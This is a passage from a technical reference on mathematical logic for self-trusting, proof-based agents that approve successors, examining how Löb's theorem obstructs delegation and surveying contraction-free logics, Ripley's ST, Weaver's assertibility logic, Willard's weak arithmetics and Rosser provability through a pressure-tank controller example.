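The natural argument for allowing b to be reused is that b describes the result of a computation. The successor's program ran and printed b, and anyone can copy the record of the run. But □A also describes the result of a computation, the checking of a proof, and a proof can be copied just as easily. The same argument therefore allows □A to be reused, so line 9 of Löb's proof goes through and self-trust makes everything provable. If we reject the argument, the delegation proof gets only as far as b, b ⊢ G, which uses b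 twice.

In CFA, "the program halts and prints b" has the same form as "some number codes a proof of A", and the three-line derivation above covers both. Treating the physical event as non-reusable doesn't separate the two statements either. Let c be "the program prints b". D2 then gives c ⊢ □(b → G), and the hardware gives c ⊢ b, so the parent needs to reuse only c, which is a statement about a program.

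If a designer gives the successor a deadline, its behavior can be described by a bounded sentence, such as "The program prints b within a million steps." "A is provable" is unbounded. A logic can allow contraction for bounded sentences alone only if the designer weakens the ordinary rules for "some." By the same derivation, those rules make "some number satisfies B" reusable once B(x) is reusable. The agent needs these rules to reason about "some action b" in D1.

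Facts that the agent has already observed are a better candidate. Ghosh points out that an added axiom can be used any number of times, even where an assumption can't. Once the parent has seen the successor take b, it can add b as an axiom, use it twice and conclude G. But the parent had to decide whether to build the successor before it acted, when b was still an assumption.

Another possibility is to describe the successor so that no reuse is needed. In place of D1 and D2, the designer supplies one premise:

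"the successor is built" ⊢ for some b, □(b → G) ⊗ b.

This means that the successor will both have a proof and act, which is true of the design. Self-trust turns □(b → G) into b → G, which combines with b to give G. The delegation argument then works without contraction, and Löb's proof can stay blocked if the logic doesn't allow □-sentences to be reused.

This success undermines the successor's licences. The successor can't take b unless it has been built, so b ⊢ "the successor is built". The parent has proved "the successor is built" ⊢ G. By cut, b ⊢ G, and this holds for every b, including "open the valve fully while the tank is at its pressure limit". The successor must prove b → G before it takes b. It reasons in the same system as its parent, so its suggester can submit this proof and its verifier will accept it.

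The original version has the same defect when the logic allows b to be reused. Before reaching D5, the parent proves b ⊢ G for an arbitrary b, which already permits any action. The argument requires D2, self-trust and one use of contraction. It doesn't require contraction for □-sentences or a specially constructed self-referential sentence, because the successor's design already connects b with the provability of a sentence about b.

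So Löb's theorem is not the only obstacle to safe delegation based on self-trust. If the successor takes a disastrous action b because of such a proof, then b → G was provable but false, so the parent's self-trust was false too. A sound system can't contain all the premises of the argument unless something outside the argument, such as a well-behaved suggester, prevents the bad actions. The sequence of theories built on ZFC avoids the problem because each successor's theory is too weak to repeat its parent's proof.

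A designer can get a similar effect by letting the parent reuse b and having the successor's verifier reject proofs that reuse it. If the premises are stated separately and the successor's system lacks contraction for □-sentences, the parent can then approve the successor. But the successor can't use the same argument to approve a successor of its own, so the method works for only one generation.

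### Classical inferences that cannot be joined

One of these arguments joined "b, so the successor was built" to "the successor was built, so G". A logic without cut would not allow this step, though it could otherwise look entirely classical.

Ripley (2013), in *Paradoxes and failures of cut*, defends such a logic, called ST for "strict-tolerant". He takes the usual rules of classical logic, omits cut and adds a truth predicate for which whatever follows from A also follows from "A is true", and vice versa. Every classically valid inference remains valid, even for sentences about truth. These inferences include excluded middle, explosion, contraction and detachment in the form A, A → B ⊢ B. But the logic can prove both A and A → B without proving B, because combining those results with detachment to get B requires cut.

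For a Curry sentence about the tank, ST proves that the sentence is true and that, if the sentence is true, the tank does not burst. Combining these results to prove that the tank does not burst would require cut, which ST lacks.

Ripley explains this through speech acts. He reads X ⊢ Y as meaning that it is out of bounds to assert X while denying Y. On this reading, cut means that if a position rules out both asserting and denying A, the position was already out of bounds. Ripley thinks paradoxical sentences are exceptions, since nobody can strictly assert or strictly deny the liar sentence, whatever else they hold. He adds weaker, tolerant forms of assertion and denial, and both are appropriate for the liar.

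An inference is valid in ST if its conclusion is not plainly false whenever its premises are plainly true. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, in *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence*, describe this as holding the conclusion to a weaker standard than the premises. The conclusion of one step may therefore be too weak to serve as a premise of the next. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) gives an example without self-reference. If one man is tall and a second is almost the same height, it is valid to infer that the second is tall. The same inference is valid from the second man to a third, but not from the first man directly to the third. Similarly, every agent in a chain could be entitled to approve the next without any of them being entitled to a conclusion about the last.

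For a single physical action, the weaker standard does no harm. A tank either bursts or holds, so if "the tank holds" is not plainly false, it is true. The difficulty is in delegation, which joins proofs in three places:

- at "some b is taken", between D1 and the rest of the argument;
- at □(b → G), between D2 and D3;
- at b → G, between D3 and D4.

Dropping cut also weakens Löb's proof, because the distribution condition depends on a single cut, as *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes. If the box means "provable without cut", cut-free proofs of A → B and A needn't combine into a cut-free proof of B, so lines 4 and 5 of the fifteen-line proof are no longer justified. Weak arithmetics that prove their own consistency for cut-free proofs, covered in a later section, also rely on this.

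If self-trust is a premise, □A ⊢ A, then the parent can't join it to anything and delegation fails. But a designer can state it the way Ripley states truth, as a rule that whatever follows from A also follows from □A. D2 can become a rule too, so that whatever follows from □(b → G) also follows from b. The parent can then argue as follows, which is again this reference's own derivation:

1. b, b → G ⊢ G, which is detachment.
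2. b, □(b → G) ⊢ G, by the trust rule.
3. b, b ⊢ G, by the rule for D2.
4. b ⊢ G, by contraction.

With D1 as a similar rule, D5 follows without cut. However, the fourth line again licenses every action. Dropping cut did not prevent this because the two rules already join proofs themselves.

The designer might instead keep self-trust as a premise and allow cut for chosen sentences. Cut is probably safe for sentences about tanks. Ripley proves that cut is safe when both proofs are classical and use no rules for truth. It is also safe when the proof of the lemma already holds in K3 with the truth predicate, or when the proof that uses the lemma holds in LP with the truth predicate. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues, in *Reaching transparent truth*, trace every failure of cut to paradoxical cases. Barrio, Pailos and Szmuc, in *A recovery operator for non-transitive approaches*, propose an operator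 to recover the safe cuts. An agent that does arithmetic needs some cuts, since Peano arithmetic loses theorems without them.

Ripley's guarantee for classical proofs doesn't cover joins that use self-trust, because self-trust is not a classical theorem. If the designer allows cut for every sentence that doesn't mention truth, then b, G and □(b → G) all qualify, and so does the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. That proof then goes through, as it did in K3. Permitting fewer sentences doesn't help. To complete the delegation argument, the parent must be able to reach b ⊢ G or "the successor is built" ⊢ G. The first gives the successor its licence at once, and the second needs only a further join at "the successor is built". A designer could forbid that join for the successor's licences, but the verifier must still allow it when the successor becomes a parent and has to show that its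 own action leads to G through the next agent's construction.

Another objection to ST matters more for an agent than for a theory of truth. Dittrich (2017), in *The inadequacy of nontransitive solutions to paradox*, points out that ST proves that the liar sentence is true and also refutes it. Zardini, in *The Final Cut*, objects that ST with truth proves things that seem repugnant on their own, even if nothing further can be concluded from them. A philosopher can reply that such theorems do no damage while they remain separate. That separation protects an agent less, because under the action rule the verifier needs only one theorem of the right form to open the valve.

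## Weaver's assertibility logic: a weaker form of self-trust

Weaver keeps detachment, contraction and cut, but weakens self-trust to the principle that a provable sentence is assertible, meaning that it has a perfect rational warrant. The logic is intuitionistic, but that alone would not remove the obstacle, since *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) shows that Löb's theorem also holds over intuitionistic arithmetic. Below, □A means "A is assertible", and Prov(A) means "A is provable in the agent's own system".

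### Knowing that a proof exists

Weaver's 2013 paper starts with four cases in which an agent knows that a proof exists but may not act. He illustrated two of them with a spaceship in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*. Suppose an engineer may build the ship only after proving A, "the ship will not blow up".

Naturalistic trust is trust in an assistant. Suppose the engineer writes a program to work out the tedious details of a proof of A, and the program reports success. Even if the engineer has proved that the program works correctly, the report establishes only Prov(A). By Löb's theorem, the engineer can't in general infer A from Prov(A), and so has to check the proof line by line despite already knowing that it will pass.

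Reflective trust raises the same problem without an assistant. The engineer may have a short proof that a procedure would produce a proof of A, even though the proof of A would be astronomically long.

A small change to the rule, letting Prov(A) license whatever A licenses, handles both cases. The engineer still can't infer A, so this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. But the change is not enough for the other two cases.

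Reflectively coherent trust concerns general claims, such as "for every throttle setting n, the hull holds". The engineer may have proved that each instance is provable, (∀n)Prov(A(n)), without being able to prove (∀n)A(n) or even that (∀n)A(n) is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some system could always infer (∀n)A(n) from (∀n)Prov(A(n)). Weaver shows that no consistent system can do this if it contains Peano arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The argument resembles Feferman's result about instances of conditional trust. The system can prove that every sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, because either a computation confirms the sentence or the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If it could then infer the general claim, it would prove its own consistency.

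Disjunctive trust concerns the sentence "A or Prov(A)". Suppose the engineer can prove that if the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true, the ship is safe, and that if the hypothesis is false, a proof of the ship's safety exists. Either way the ship should be safe. But the engineer has proved neither A nor Prov(A), so even the more generous rule doesn't permit the engineer to act.

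Ignoring all mentions of provability would allow too many inferences. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Deleting both mentions of proof leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

### The axioms for assertibility

Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, takes a proof to be a piece of language that compels rational acceptance of its conclusion. This is broader than a derivation in a fixed system. The 2013 system uses the following axioms for the numerical case:

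| Axiom | Reason |
|---|---|
| □(A ∨ B) ↔ (□A ∨ □B) | a proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B |
| □(A ∧ B) ↔ (□A ∧ □B) | a single proof can contain proofs of both A and B |
| (∃n)□A(n) → □(∃n)A(n) | a proof about one particular number proves that there is such a number |
| (∀n)□A(n) ↔ □(∀n)A(n) | a single proof can contain proofs of all the instances |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | joining the two proofs gives a proof of B |
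| A → □A (capture) | a proof must be recognisable as one, so a proof of A also proves that A has a proof |

Weaver accepts the axiom for "for all" on the condition that a proof may have infinitely many parts, because otherwise separate proofs for every number would not make up a single proof. A sentence can therefore be assertible even if no machine could write out its warrant. Moreover, no program could list exactly the assertible sentences. Weaver keeps excluded middle for sentences of ordinary arithmetic, so capture and the axiom for "or" imply that either A or ¬A is assertible for every such sentence A. No consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms proves one of the two for every such A.

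The axiom for "some" works in only one direction. Weaver points out that if we have a proof that there is a proof of "some number has property A", we can't find the number without assuming that the second proof is sound.

The system also lacks the converse of capture, □A → A, which Weaver calls release. He objects to release as a general law, even though a perfect justification for a falsehood sounds impossible, because it would affirm the soundness of all proofs, including those that use release. He compares it to an axiom that asserts the consistency of the system it belongs to. Someone who trusts a system can reasonably add the claim that the original system is consistent, but not the claim that the enlarged system is consistent too.

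### The liar sentence and the cost of release

Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible", so that L is equivalent to ¬□L.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬□L by definition, but □L by capture. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. By capture, □¬L.
3. So if □L, then both L and ¬L are assertible, which gives □(0 = 1).

The first line shows that ¬□L leads to a contradiction, but in intuitionistic logic this doesn't prove □L, so the argument stops there. Adding release, □L → L, creates a paradox. Together with ¬L, it gives ¬□L, which is L, so the system proves both L and ¬L.

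Adding excluded middle for □L is also harmful. If □L holds, the third line gives □(0 = 1). If ¬□L holds, then so does L, which contradicts ¬L and again yields □(0 = 1). The system would therefore prove that 0 = 1, and hence every sentence, is assertible, though it still couldn't infer 0 = 1 without release.

If the system is consistent, it doesn't prove that 0 = 1 is *not* assertible either. If it did, then by the third line L would not be assertible, so L would hold, contradicting ¬L. The system therefore proves ¬¬□(0 = 1). In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proves the same result in a newer system and takes it to mean that we can't rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) adds that we have "no external guarantee" that an ever-growing set of axioms will stay consistent.

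Adding release only for a harmless sentence such as "the tank does not burst" fails. The following extension of the liar argument, which is original to this reference, shows why. Let A be any sentence and let P be equivalent to □P → A.

1. Suppose P. By capture □P, and so A. The system therefore proves P → A.
2. By capture and the axiom for conditionals, □P → □A.
3. Now suppose release for A, □A → A. Then □P → A, which is P.
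4. From P and the first line, A.

So the system proves (□A → A) → A for every sentence A. Löb's theorem requires the system to have *proved* self-trust for A, but here supposing release for A is enough. Adopting release only for sentences of the form b → G would therefore license every action, as self-trust did.

### What the system proves about itself

The 2013 construction starts with a theory S in the language of arithmetic that includes Peano arithmetic. Weaver adds the assertibility predicate and its axioms, extends induction and the laws of logic to sentences about assertibility, and calls the result S□. Under one further axiom, the jump axiom, all these other axioms are assertible.

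Weaver shows in Theorem 3.1 that S□ proves the single general statement that every theorem of S□ is assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line. If a line is an axiom, the jump axiom makes it assertible, and capture does the same for the jump axiom itself. If a line follows by detachment from earlier assertible lines, the axiom for conditionals makes it assertible too (detachment under "for all" also uses the axiom for "for all"). The last line is therefore assertible.

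S□ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the argument above for reflective coherence, it proves that for every n, "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Theorem 3.1 makes each of these sentences assertible, and the axiom for "for all" combines them into □("S□ is consistent"). Gödel's theorem still prevents S□ from proving "S□ is consistent" itself.

Löb's theorem applies to Prov in S□ as it does in any such system. Using it on the sentence □A would require proving Prov(□A) → □A. Theorem 3.1 gives only Prov(□A) → □□A, and removing the extra box would require release.

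Theorem 3.2 shows when assertibility is safe to rely on. If S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true statements of arithmetic, and A is a false arithmetical sentence, then S□ proves neither A nor □A, nor A with any larger finite number of boxes in front. The proof builds up a set of rejected sentences in stages:

- Stage 0 rejects every false sentence of arithmetic and no sentence of the form □A.
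- Each later stage also rejects □A if the stage before it rejected A.
- A conditional is rejected from the first stage that rejects its consequent but not its antecedent.

Weaver checks that no axiom of S□ is ever rejected and that detachment never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one, so no theorem is ever rejected. But if A is false, A is rejected at stage 0, □A at stage 1, □□A at stage 2, and so on. S□ cannot have release because 0 = 1 is rejected at stage 0 but □(0 = 1) is not, and so the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is rejected there.

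The theorem is about arithmetic, but the proof also works for sentences about tanks and valves if stage 0 rejects false physical sentences too and the agent's physical axioms are true. Under these conditions, if S□ proves □(a → G), then a → G is true. This extension is original to this reference.

### The box rule

Weaver uses these theorems to relax the conditions for acting. Under his box rule, if A licenses an action, □A licenses it too. This settles all four cases:

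| Case | The agent has proved | It can therefore prove |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | Prov(A) | □A |
| Reflective trust | Prov(A) | □A |
| Reflectively coherent trust | (∀n)Prov(A(n)) | (∀n)□A(n), and so □(∀n)A(n) |
| Disjunctive trust | A ∨ Prov(A) | □A ∨ □A, and so □A |

The engineer can now build the spaceship. In the Riemann hypothesis example, the engineer needs to assume that the hypothesis is either true or false. S□ allows this because the hypothesis can be stated in arithmetic, where excluded middle holds.

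The rule also avoids the mistake that came from deleting mentions of proof. The agent can't go from "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1" to □("if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1"), because Theorem 3.1 leads from Prov(A) to □A but not back, and the axioms don't allow a step from □A → □B to □(A → B).

Some of Weaver's other systems have a similar release *rule*, which lets a system that has proved □A outright add A. The box rule gives the agent the practical benefit of using the release rule once, at the end of a proof. Weaver leaves the release rule out of the 2013 system because it would complicate Theorem 3.1. If a proof of A used the rule k times, the system could conclude only A with k + 1 boxes in front of it.

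Weaver notes that the release rule can be used only when no temporary premises are active, so, like the similar rule in PKF, it doesn't help with delegation.

### Consistency is not enough

The box rule depends on S being sound, which S□ can't establish. Weaver shows that consistency alone guarantees little. Any model of S becomes a model of S□ if we declare every sentence assertible, because all the axioms then hold. So S□ is consistent whenever S is, but in that case S□ also can't prove of any sentence that it is *not* assertible. An agent could therefore never prove inside S□ that "if the valve opens, the tank bursts" has no warrant.

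Weaver's example of a dangerous base theory is Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this theory, by Gödel's second theorem. The false axiom implies that Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1. Since S□ includes Peano arithmetic, it proves that 0 = 1 is provable in S□. By Theorem 3.1 it then proves □(0 = 1).

This is disastrous for an agent. S□ proves "if 0 = 1, then A" for every A, so □(0 = 1) gives □A for every A. The box rule then permits every action, including opening the valve fully while the tank is at its pressure limit. Under the original action rule, the same false axiom might have done no harm. The axiom concerns only a non-existent proof in arithmetic, and the agent would still have needed facts about steel to prove that the tank would hold.

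A classical agent that acts on proof also needs a sound system, so the box rule doesn't introduce a new kind of assumption. But it makes errors in that assumption more serious, since one false statement about proofs can license everything. The designer needs good reason to believe the arithmetic as well as the physical axioms, and a proof of consistency is not enough.

### Approving a successor

The box rule alone doesn't allow delegation. The parent gets □(b → G) from a successor's proof of b → G. If the successor takes b, capture gives □b, and so □G. The parent has then proved "if the successor is built, then □G". The action rule requires either "if the successor is built, then G" or that whole conditional inside a box, and the parent has neither.

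Weaver therefore changes the licence itself and puts the boxes on the goal. Write □ᵏG for G with k boxes in front of it. In the interview, his example is a parent that accepts □⁹G and a successor that accepts only □⁸G. In terms of the action rule, the parent needs a proof of a → □⁹G and the successor needs a proof of b → □⁸G. The delegation argument becomes:

1. If the parent builds the successor, the successor takes some action b (D1).
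2. If the successor takes b, it has proved b → □⁸G (D2).
3. By Theorem 3.1, □(b → □⁸G). This replaces D3.
4. Since b is taken, capture gives □b.
5. By the axiom for conditionals, □□⁸G, which is □⁹G. This replaces D4.
6. So if the parent builds the successor, □⁹G. This is the licence that the parent needs, and it replaces D5.

For D1, Weaver suggests that the parent might already know a brute-force way to reach the goal and want the successor only to find a faster one. Alternatively, the designer could count an exhaustive but unsuccessful search as an acceptable outcome.

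The successor can approve an agent that requires □⁷G, and so on down to an agent that must prove b → G with no boxes. That agent can't use the argument to approve another. Because G implies □G, every proof that meets a successor's standard can be turned into one that meets its parent's.

The argument also escapes the problem that arose for contraction-free logics, where the parent's reasoning gave the successor a licence for anything. Here, lines 2 to 5 produce a proof of b → □⁹G for every b, including opening the valve fully. But the successor needs b → □⁸G, and it can't remove the extra box without release. (This comparison and the next argument are this reference's own.)

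Theorem 3.2 covers these finite chains if the agents' axioms are true. Suppose the successor takes b after proving b → □⁸G, but G is false. Then stage 0 rejects G, and stage 8 rejects □⁸G. No stage rejects "b is taken", because it is true. So stage 8 rejects b → □⁸G, which means it can't be a theorem. But the successor proved it, so G must be true, and the boxes have not weakened the outcome.

The remaining drawback is the countdown. Weaver's agents all share the same axioms, unlike the agents in the sequence built on ZFC, but the countdown now happens in the licence. A designer could start with a trillion boxes, since arithmetic can describe a stack of boxes by its height, and a trillion rewrites may be enough. The gain is modest, though, because the classical sequence could also start with a trillion levels.

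Weaver points out that the licences also don't respect the box rule. If the successor could act on b → □⁸G with any number j of boxes around the whole conditional, the parent would obtain only □ʲ⁺⁹G, with no limit on j. He suggests that transfinite numbers of boxes could solve this, but doesn't develop the idea.

### An endless chain

One might try to end the countdown by giving every agent the same licence, a proof of a → X, where X is "for some k, □ᵏG". This fails because the axiom for "some" works in only one direction. The parent can reach □X, but to get back to X it would have to move "for some k" outside the box. Adding the missing direction would make things worse. The system would then prove □X → X, and since it also proves (□X → X) → X, it would prove X for every goal, even 0 = 1. (This, too, is this reference's own analysis.)

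Weaver solves this by leaving the number of boxes unspecified. He adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … to the base theory, with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on, and calls the result S*. Adding assertibility to S* as before gives S*□. The first agent acts on a proof of a → □^κ₁ G, its successor acts on a proof of b → □^κ₂ G, and each later agent uses the next constant.

The delegation argument works as it did with nine and eight boxes. If the successor takes b, it has proved b → □^κ₂ G, so □(b → □^κ₂ G) holds by Theorem 3.1. Capture gives □b, so the axiom for conditionals gives □□^κ₂ G. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, this is □^κ₁ G, as the parent requires.

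All the agents reason in the same system, and there is no last agent. Replacing each constant with the next one turns every agent into its successor without changing what it can prove, even though the agents' standards seem to get stricter. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard".

He assumes that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for S*□, and argues only that S* is consistent if S is. Any finite number of the new axioms can be true together, since we can set the last constant to 0 and count upward from there. But his own example of a false base theory showed that consistency isn't enough. Theorem 3.2 requires a sound base theory, and S* isn't sound for the ordinary whole numbers. No whole numbers satisfy all the new axioms at once, because they would have to decrease forever.

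This gap in the argument can't be filled, because the two theorems can't both hold for S*□. The following derivation is this reference's own:

1. For each number n, S*□ proves κ₁ ≠ n. For example, κ₁ = κ₅ + 4, so κ₁ isn't 3. These proofs all follow one pattern, so S*□ proves (∀n)Prov(κ₁ ≠ n).
2. By Theorem 3.1, (∀n)□(κ₁ ≠ n).
3. By the axiom for "for all", □(∀n)(κ₁ ≠ n). This says that it is assertible that κ₁ differs from every number.
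4. S*□ also proves that some number equals κ₁, namely κ₁ itself. By capture, this is assertible too.
5. The two assertible sentences contradict each other, so □(0 = 1).

So if Theorem 3.1 carries over, Theorem 3.2 doesn't. S*□ may still be consistent, but its licences are worthless because it can prove □A for every A from □(0 = 1). Taking □^κ₂ G for A gives □^κ₁ G, so the first agent may take any action. The same holds for every later agent.

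Giving up the axiom for "for all" would not fix this. Capture applies to numbers as well as to whole sentences, so if κ₁ equals the number n, then □(κ₁ = n). The second line gives □(κ₁ ≠ n) for the same n, and □(0 = 1) follows again. A designer could forbid both capture and the axiom for "for all" in sentences that mention the constants. The delegation argument might still work, because it uses capture only for "b is taken". But Theorem 3.1 and the claim that the restricted system never makes a falsehood assertible would both need new proofs.

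If κ₁ really were some very large number, the chain would be finite, so Theorem 3.2 would apply to it and the problem would disappear.

Weaver wrote in his paper that the problem of delegated action, as people then posed it, was unlikely to have any standard solution. By the time MIRI interviewed him, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had proved a theorem that made this suspicion precise. Weaver told MIRI that "something essential is missing" from the description of the problem. Of the available approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", which also relies on an unspecified number that falls by one with each successor. But he thought researchers should also look for ways to change the problem.

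One such change, from his 2013 paper, is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. Its reports then fall under naturalistic trust, and the box rule covers them without any countdown or special constants. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The first agent would still have to take every action itself.

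## Weaker arithmetics and altered notions of proof

Löb's theorem can also fail in classical logic if provability lacks one of the three derivability conditions. This happens when the arithmetic is too weak to establish a condition, or when "proof" has a nonstandard definition. Several systems of this kind prove their own consistency. D3 needs a different property, soundness for b → G, and most of the difficulty is in getting from consistency to that soundness.

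### Arithmetic without total multiplication

In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) sorts arithmetics by which operations their axioms declare total, meaning that the operation gives a value for every input. The negative results in the table build on work by Pavel Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others.

| Declared total | What the system can certify about itself |
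|---|---|
| nothing | some systems certify that ordinary proofs are consistent |
| adding 1 | no natural system certifies ordinary proofs |
| adding 1, and addition | some systems certify tableau proofs |
| adding 1, addition and multiplication | no natural system certifies tableau proofs |

An ordinary proof may use detachment freely, while a tableau proof, the kind that also suits LP, has no cut. A system without total multiplication can still express facts about products by treating "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers. It can prove, for example, that the order of the factors doesn't matter, but it can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

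A universal sentence states that every number passes some finite check, and an existential sentence states that some number does. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, builds a system from a base theory such as Peano arithmetic. The system's axioms cover addition and doubling, settle every bounded sentence, and state of each universal sentence that it is true if the base theory proves it. The last axiom states that no universal sentence and its negation are both provable from the system's axioms, including this one.

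The system takes its own consistency as an axiom rather than deriving it from anything simpler. Consistency is an axiom because a proof without cut can use axioms but not earlier theorems. In most systems, such an axiom produces a contradiction. Willard's difficult result is that it doesn't here, provided that the axioms of the base theory are true. The result also holds for a slightly stronger kind of proof, which may use universal or existential lemmas.

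The result breaks down when numbers can grow too fast. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1. After 300 squarings, the number has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. With total multiplication, a short proof can show that there is a number large enough to code far longer proofs, and Willard attributes the return of Gödel's argument to this. More complex lemmas have the same effect. If a proof may use lemmas such as "for every v, there is a number 2¹⁶ times as large", it can double the exponent at each step and reach numbers with 2ⁿ digits in about n steps.

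Willard thinks engineers could accept the restriction. His systems can prove that floating-point multiplication with rounding is total, and that the left and right halves of a product always exist as two separate numbers.

### From consistency to soundness

A consistent system can prove falsehoods, as Weaver's false base theory showed. But if a consistent system proves a universal sentence, that sentence is normally true. Suppose b → G means that the pressure stays below the limit at every minute after the valve opens.

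1. Suppose the system proves b → G, but it is false.
2. Then the pressure reaches the limit at some particular minute, and a finite check confirms this.
3. The system can reproduce the check, so it also proves the negation of b → G.
4. The system is therefore inconsistent.

A parent that can carry out this argument and has the consistency of the successor's system as an axiom gets D3 for goals like "the tank never bursts", but not for "the tank is eventually empty", because no finite check can refute the latter.

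Willard's system has its own consistency as an axiom but can't carry out the third step in general. The proof that reproduces the check may have a much larger code number than the minute in question, and the system can't always show that such a number exists. This weakness lets the system assert its own consistency without contradiction. But self-trust for the universal sentence γ, "γ is not provable", still leads to a contradiction, as it did in the LP arithmetics, because the argument uses necessitation but neither of the other derivability conditions. Willard reports that essentially no system weaker than Peano arithmetic can prove self-trust for all universal sentences at once.

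He does obtain two weaker forms. An extended version of his system proves "if A has a proof, then A" for every bounded or existential A, where "proof" means a proof with simple lemmas. For a universal sentence, it proves only that if "every number passes the check" has a proof, then every number that has a square passes. This restriction excludes no numbers, since every whole number has a square, but the system can't prove that every number has one.

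The diluted version is enough for a limited kind of delegation. The argument for this, which is this reference's own, assumes that the successor chooses from a fixed list of actions, that a finite check can determine whether G holds, and that the designer's axioms about the tank and the successor are true universal sentences. A number is a record if it encodes a complete run of the successor, including the proof it accepted. Then b → G means that G holds whenever a record ends in b.

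1. Suppose a record h ends in b. By D2, h contains a proof of b → G.
2. By diluted trust, G holds if h has a square.
3. Suppose the successor's design limits records to d binary digits. The parent can show that h has a square by starting from 1 and doubling about 2d times.
4. So G holds.

The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same system. These steps also prove b → G for every b on the list, the flaw that ruined delegation in contraction-free logics. Here the proof does no damage because its 2d doublings don't fit into a record of d digits, so the successor reaches its limit before it can read the proof. No shorter proof exists. If one did, the successor could use it to open the valve fully, and the record of that run would refute b → G. The system would then be inconsistent, contrary to Willard's theorem.

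If the designer adds the axiom that every number has a square, Gödel's theorem applies to the agent again, because the third step shrinks to one line, the proof fits, and the successor may do anything.

Without that axiom, the parent needs only about 2d doublings instead of a search through all proofs of up to d digits. But the parent's proof is longer than any record it covers. To approve another agent, a successor must fit such a proof into its own record, so each agent in a chain must impose a shorter limit than the one before, until no useful proof fits.

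### When the first proof wins

A different approach keeps full arithmetic and changes what counts as a proof. Every proof has a code number, which puts proofs in order. A sentence is Rosser-provable, after the logician J. Barkley Rosser, if it has a proof that comes before every proof of its negation. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) writes this as a comparison between "A is provable" and "¬A is provable" that holds if A's proof comes first.

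Peano arithmetic can prove that no contradiction is Rosser-provable. It has a proof of 0 = 0 with some code number k. A proof of 0 ≠ 0 would count as a Rosser proof only if its code number were below k, and Peano arithmetic can prove, by checking each number below k, that none of them codes such a proof. The same argument works for any sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones, but it can't prove that the two notions agree.

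*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi 2019) explains that, given this consistency proof, distribution and internal necessitation can't both hold, since Löb's theorem would follow. How the designer orders the proofs determines whether distribution, internal necessitation, or both fail.

None of them gives the agent D3. Necessitation holds for every version of Rosser provability, so the argument about γ still works when γ says "γ is not Rosser-provable". No consistent system of this kind can therefore have self-trust for every sentence. Restricting self-trust to sentences of the form b → G doesn't help, because D2 and D3 together still yield b → G for every b without using any derivability condition. (Both points are this reference's own.)

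Rosser's idea suggests taking action a if a proof of a → G comes before any proof of a → ¬G. This isn't quite Rosser provability, because a → ¬G is not the negation of a → G. But it answers an objection to the earlier rule, which required that no proof of disaster exist, a condition a verifier could never confirm by searching. Under the new rule, the verifier only has to search the numbers smaller than the code of the proof it has been given. This search is finite, but impractically long unless the proof is very short.

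Like the earlier rule, this one matters most when the axioms conflict. Suppose the controller has two pressure gauges and takes both readings as axioms. One reads five bar, at which the valve is safe to open, and the other reads nine, at which opening it bursts the tank. If the proof of safety from the first gauge has code number 40 and the earliest proof of disaster has code number 55, the controller opens the valve. If the designer renumbers the symbols so that the second gauge's axiom has a smaller code, the proof of disaster may come first. The controller would then leave the valve shut, although neither the tank nor the evidence has changed.

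Two licences may also fail to combine. Suppose the earliest proofs have these code numbers, chosen for illustration:

| Goal | a leads to the goal | a leads to its failure |
|---|---|---|
| the tank holds | 10 | 50 |
| the alarm stays silent | 20 | 60 |
| the tank holds and the alarm stays silent | 70 | 55 |

The rule lets the controller take action a, opening the valve, to keep the tank whole or to keep the alarm silent, but not to do both. A proof of the joint goal has to contain proofs of both parts, which puts it at 70. A proof that the joint goal fails needs only one more step after the proof that the tank bursts, so it comes first, at 55.

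Distribution fails in the same way. "A" and "if A then B" can each have a proof that comes before any proof of its negation, while the combined proof of B comes after a proof of ¬B. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022), in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics*, describe a related consequence. With distribution, "no contradiction is Rosser-provable" is equivalent to the claim that A and ¬A are never both Rosser-provable. Without distribution, a system may prove the first claim but not every instance of the second. A parent could then prove that its successor will never accept 0 = 1 without being able to prove that it will never accept both a sentence and its negation.

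### Agents that may not know what they believe

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* directly removes internal necessitation from a logic in which the box stands for belief. Under this reading, the axiom means that an agent that believes A also believes that it believes A, which philosophers call positive introspection. The paper keeps distribution, necessitation and the ban on contradictory beliefs, and adds a weaker principle, Reasonable Belief, under which an agent believes A only if its beliefs leave open that it knows A. A second version requires only that the agent's knowledge leave this open.

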